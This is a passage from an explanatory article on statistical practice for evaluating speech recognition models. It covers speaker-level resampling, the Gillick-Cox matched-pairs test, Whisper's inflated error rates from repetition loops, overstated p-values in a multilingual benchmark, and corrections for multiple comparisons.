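| B's advantage, in points | Noisier | 1.97 | 1.69 to 2.24 | 1.44 to 2.63 |

On the noisier recordings, drawing speakers makes the interval for system A more than four times as wide, but the interval for B's advantage only doubles in width and stays well above zero.

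In the same paper, Liu and Peng split each speaker's recordings into smaller blocks of sentences with related wording, which gave narrower intervals for system A's WER. They think drawing whole speakers may be too cautious. But using smaller blocks assumes that a model's errors on differently worded sentences from one person are independent. This is doubtful when the accent and microphone stay the same, so drawing whole speakers seems safer.

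An older alternative is a test that Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, proposed for connected speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, explains how it works. The recordings are first cut into segments at words that both systems got right. For each segment, Z is the number of errors by system A minus the number by system B. In the chapter's example, four segments have Z values of 2, −1, −1 and 1, so A made 0.25 more errors per segment. With n segments, the test statistic is

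W = (mean of Z) / (standard deviation of Z / √n)

With more than about 50 segments, a W above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Gillick and Cox also discussed McNemar's test, which treats every word as a separate trial. It requires independent errors, so they found it more suitable for recognisers of isolated words. The tool sc_stats, from the US standards institute NIST, runs the matched-pairs test, and ISIP's *Scoring* is a tutorial for it.

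Splitting recordings into segments at correctly recognised words made sense when a recogniser's language model looked back only two words, because an error had little influence beyond the next few words. Whisper's decoder uses all the text it has written for the recording, so an early error can affect everything after it. Treating short segments as independent also ignores the correlation between errors on the same speaker's speech. For current models, whole recordings are better segments, or all of a speaker's recordings together if there are enough speakers.

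### From these languages to other languages

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, separated the two sources of chance variation in multilingual benchmarks of text models. They asked four language models questions in several languages and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, it averaged only 0.7 to 1.5 points, which includes variation from the choice of questions and from the randomness of the models' answers.

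The Challenge's best baseline, XEUS, had a mean CER of 40.2%, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points across languages. If the 149 languages were a random sample, the margin for the mean would be 1.96 × 25.2 / √149, or 4.0 points. The choice of recordings adds much less uncertainty to the mean. If each language's score had a margin of 5.2 points, those errors would mostly cancel out, and by themselves would give the mean a margin of only 5.2 / √149, or about 0.4 points.

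The smaller margin is enough for a claim about these 149 languages, but a claim about low-resource languages in general needs the larger one. Even the larger margin is optimistic, because languages with public recordings aren't a random sample of all languages.

The same distinction applies to the intervals Keren and colleagues give for Omnilingual ASR. The largest LLM version has a mean CER of 18.0% ± 1.2 on low-resource languages and 3.13% ± 0.7 on high-resource ones. If the first interval comes from the usual formula, the standard deviation across the 546 low-resource languages is about 14 points, so the mean is fairly precise but a poor prediction for any single language. The CTC version's mean on low-resource languages is 18.6% ± 1.2. The two intervals overlap, but both versions transcribed the same languages, so checking whether the LLM version's 0.6-point lead is consistent requires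 the difference for each language.

Keren and colleagues left out languages with less than 30 minutes of validation data, to have enough evidence for each language they kept. This makes each language's scores more reliable, but it removes the languages with the least data, on which the model may well do worse. Each language in the Challenge has ten minutes of test audio, so none would meet this threshold.

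The Challenge's average score for each model's 15 worst languages exaggerates how badly the model does on them. Some languages get into that group because their test recordings happened to be unusually hard for the model. Choosing the 15 languages using the development recordings and scoring them on the test recordings would remove most of this bias.

### A mean that doubled

Confidence intervals are least trustworthy when a few recordings can dominate the score. Keren and colleagues ran several models on both the development and the test recordings of 76 languages in Common Voice 22. These are the average CERs:

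| Model | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 103.6% | 111.7% |
| Whisper medium | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| Whisper large v3 | 27.3% | 55.6% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 300M CTC version | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 7B LLM version | 5.5% | 6.4% |

Whisper large v3's error rate doubled, while none of the others rose by more than about 8 points. The test recordings can't be twice as hard in general. On FLEURS, Whisper large v3 had almost the same CER on both parts, at 22.0% and 22.6%.

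Repetition loops are the most likely explanation. Suppose a language has 20 test recordings of 40 characters each, and Whisper adds 1,000 characters of repeated text to one of them. The language's CER rises by 1,000 / 800, or 125 percentage points, and the mean over 76 languages rises by 1.6 points. About 17 such recordings across all the languages would account for the whole gap.

The largest Omnilingual model beats Whisper by 21.8 points on one part and 49.2 on the other. The data are far too imprecise to justify reporting either lead to a tenth of a point.

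The bootstrap can't fully solve this, because it only reuses recordings already in the test set. If a model gets into a loop once in 200 recordings, a test set of 100 recordings has a 61% chance of containing no loops. Every bootstrap draw would then have no loops either, and the interval would be much too narrow. Comparing the development and test scores is an easy way to notice the problem. Capping each recording's error rate at 100% should also make the mean much more stable.

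### PazaBench's p-values

Muchai and colleagues publish the number of test recordings for each language in PazaBench, so readers can see which languages' results need more caution. To compare groups of models, they use the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether the average rank differs between groups by more than expected by chance. Dunn's test then compares the groups two at a time. They report p-values below 10⁻²⁰⁰ for differences between the three model designs (encoder-only, encoder-decoder and LLM-based).

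A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same. The Kruskal-Wallis test calculates it on the assumption that the scores are independent, but PazaBench's 3,168 scores come from only 52 models. Running one model on 61 test sets produces 61 scores but only one example of its design. Many of the models are also related. Whisper and its derivatives make up 18 of the 52, so they supply about a third of the scores.

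The published medians are enough to repeat the test with fewer, more independent observations. For three groups, p is approximately e^(−H/2), where H is the test statistic:

| One observation is | Observations | H | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's CER on one test set (as published) | 3,168 | 924.8 | about 10⁻²⁰¹ |
| One model's median CER | 52 | 25.6 | 0.000003 |
| The average of those medians in one model family | 17 | 6.7 | 0.04 |
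| The same, with the three Whisper families merged | 15 | 4.9 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are rough because they use few observations and depend on how one groups the families. But they show that nearly all the apparent certainty comes from counting the same models many times. The designs may still differ in accuracy, but fifteen or so families are too few to establish it, especially when their training languages differ so much.

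When models share test sets, a hard set raises most models' error rates together. This adds variation that a paired test would remove, and by itself it can make a real difference harder to detect. The Friedman test accounts for this variation by ranking the models separately on each test set, but related models still aren't independent.

A very small p-value for a difference between language families can be misleading when the benchmark covers few languages from a family. Muchai and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶⁵ for the finding that Afroasiatic languages have higher CERs than their WERs predict, but the benchmark has only nine Afroasiatic languages. Results from 52 models on Amharic all come from one language, so they can't be counted as 52 independent samples of the family.

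The reported interval for the correlation between WER and CER, 0.61 to 0.67, is also too narrow. The correlation rises to 0.81 when the English-only models are removed. The interval apparently covers chance variation among the scores but not the choice of models, which matters far more. Resampling whole model families and whole languages in the bootstrap would give a more realistic range.

### Chance winners

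Suppose the builder compares two equally good models on 39 languages and tests each language at the 5% level. On average, about two languages will show a significant difference by chance, and the probability of at least one is 86%. With 52 models, there are 1,326 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair on every language would produce about 2,600 false differences.

The top model in a table tends to look better than it is, as does the best of several versions of one model. If 52 equally good models had independent sampling errors with the 5.2-point margin from the ten-minute example, the winner's measured WER would be about 6 points too low. The effect is smaller when models make the same mistakes, but a model that leads on one language by a point or two may still be ahead by chance.

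Three common corrections make the tests stricter. Suppose a comparison on five languages gives these p-values, in order:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

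Without a correction, four results would count as significant. Bonferroni divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm applies that same limit to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each larger one, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%, and Holm never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit and all smaller ones. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, which suits a search for languages worth investigating. Holm is better for a public claim that a model wins on particular languages.

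Muchai and colleagues applied Holm's correction to their pairwise comparisons of designs. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for the dependence between scores, which makes the p-values too small.

For a claim about the whole benchmark, one test across languages is often enough. If two models were equally good, each would have a one-half probability of winning any given language. Omnilingual ASR's 65 wins over Whisper in 81 FLEURS languages would then have a probability below one in a million. Its 24 wins in 34 widely spoken languages give a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence. The smallest Omnilingual model's 37 wins in 81 could easily be due to chance. These figures treat languages as independent, so they somewhat overstate the evidence when many are closely related.

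When comparing many models, Sälevä and colleagues suggest recomputing the ranking on resampled data. Their free toolkit, reuben, does this repeatedly and records each model's rank every time. A leaderboard could then report that one model came first in 60% of the resamples, or that another ranged from second to seventh. To do this for speech, outsiders need each model's error counts for every recording and anonymous speaker identifiers.
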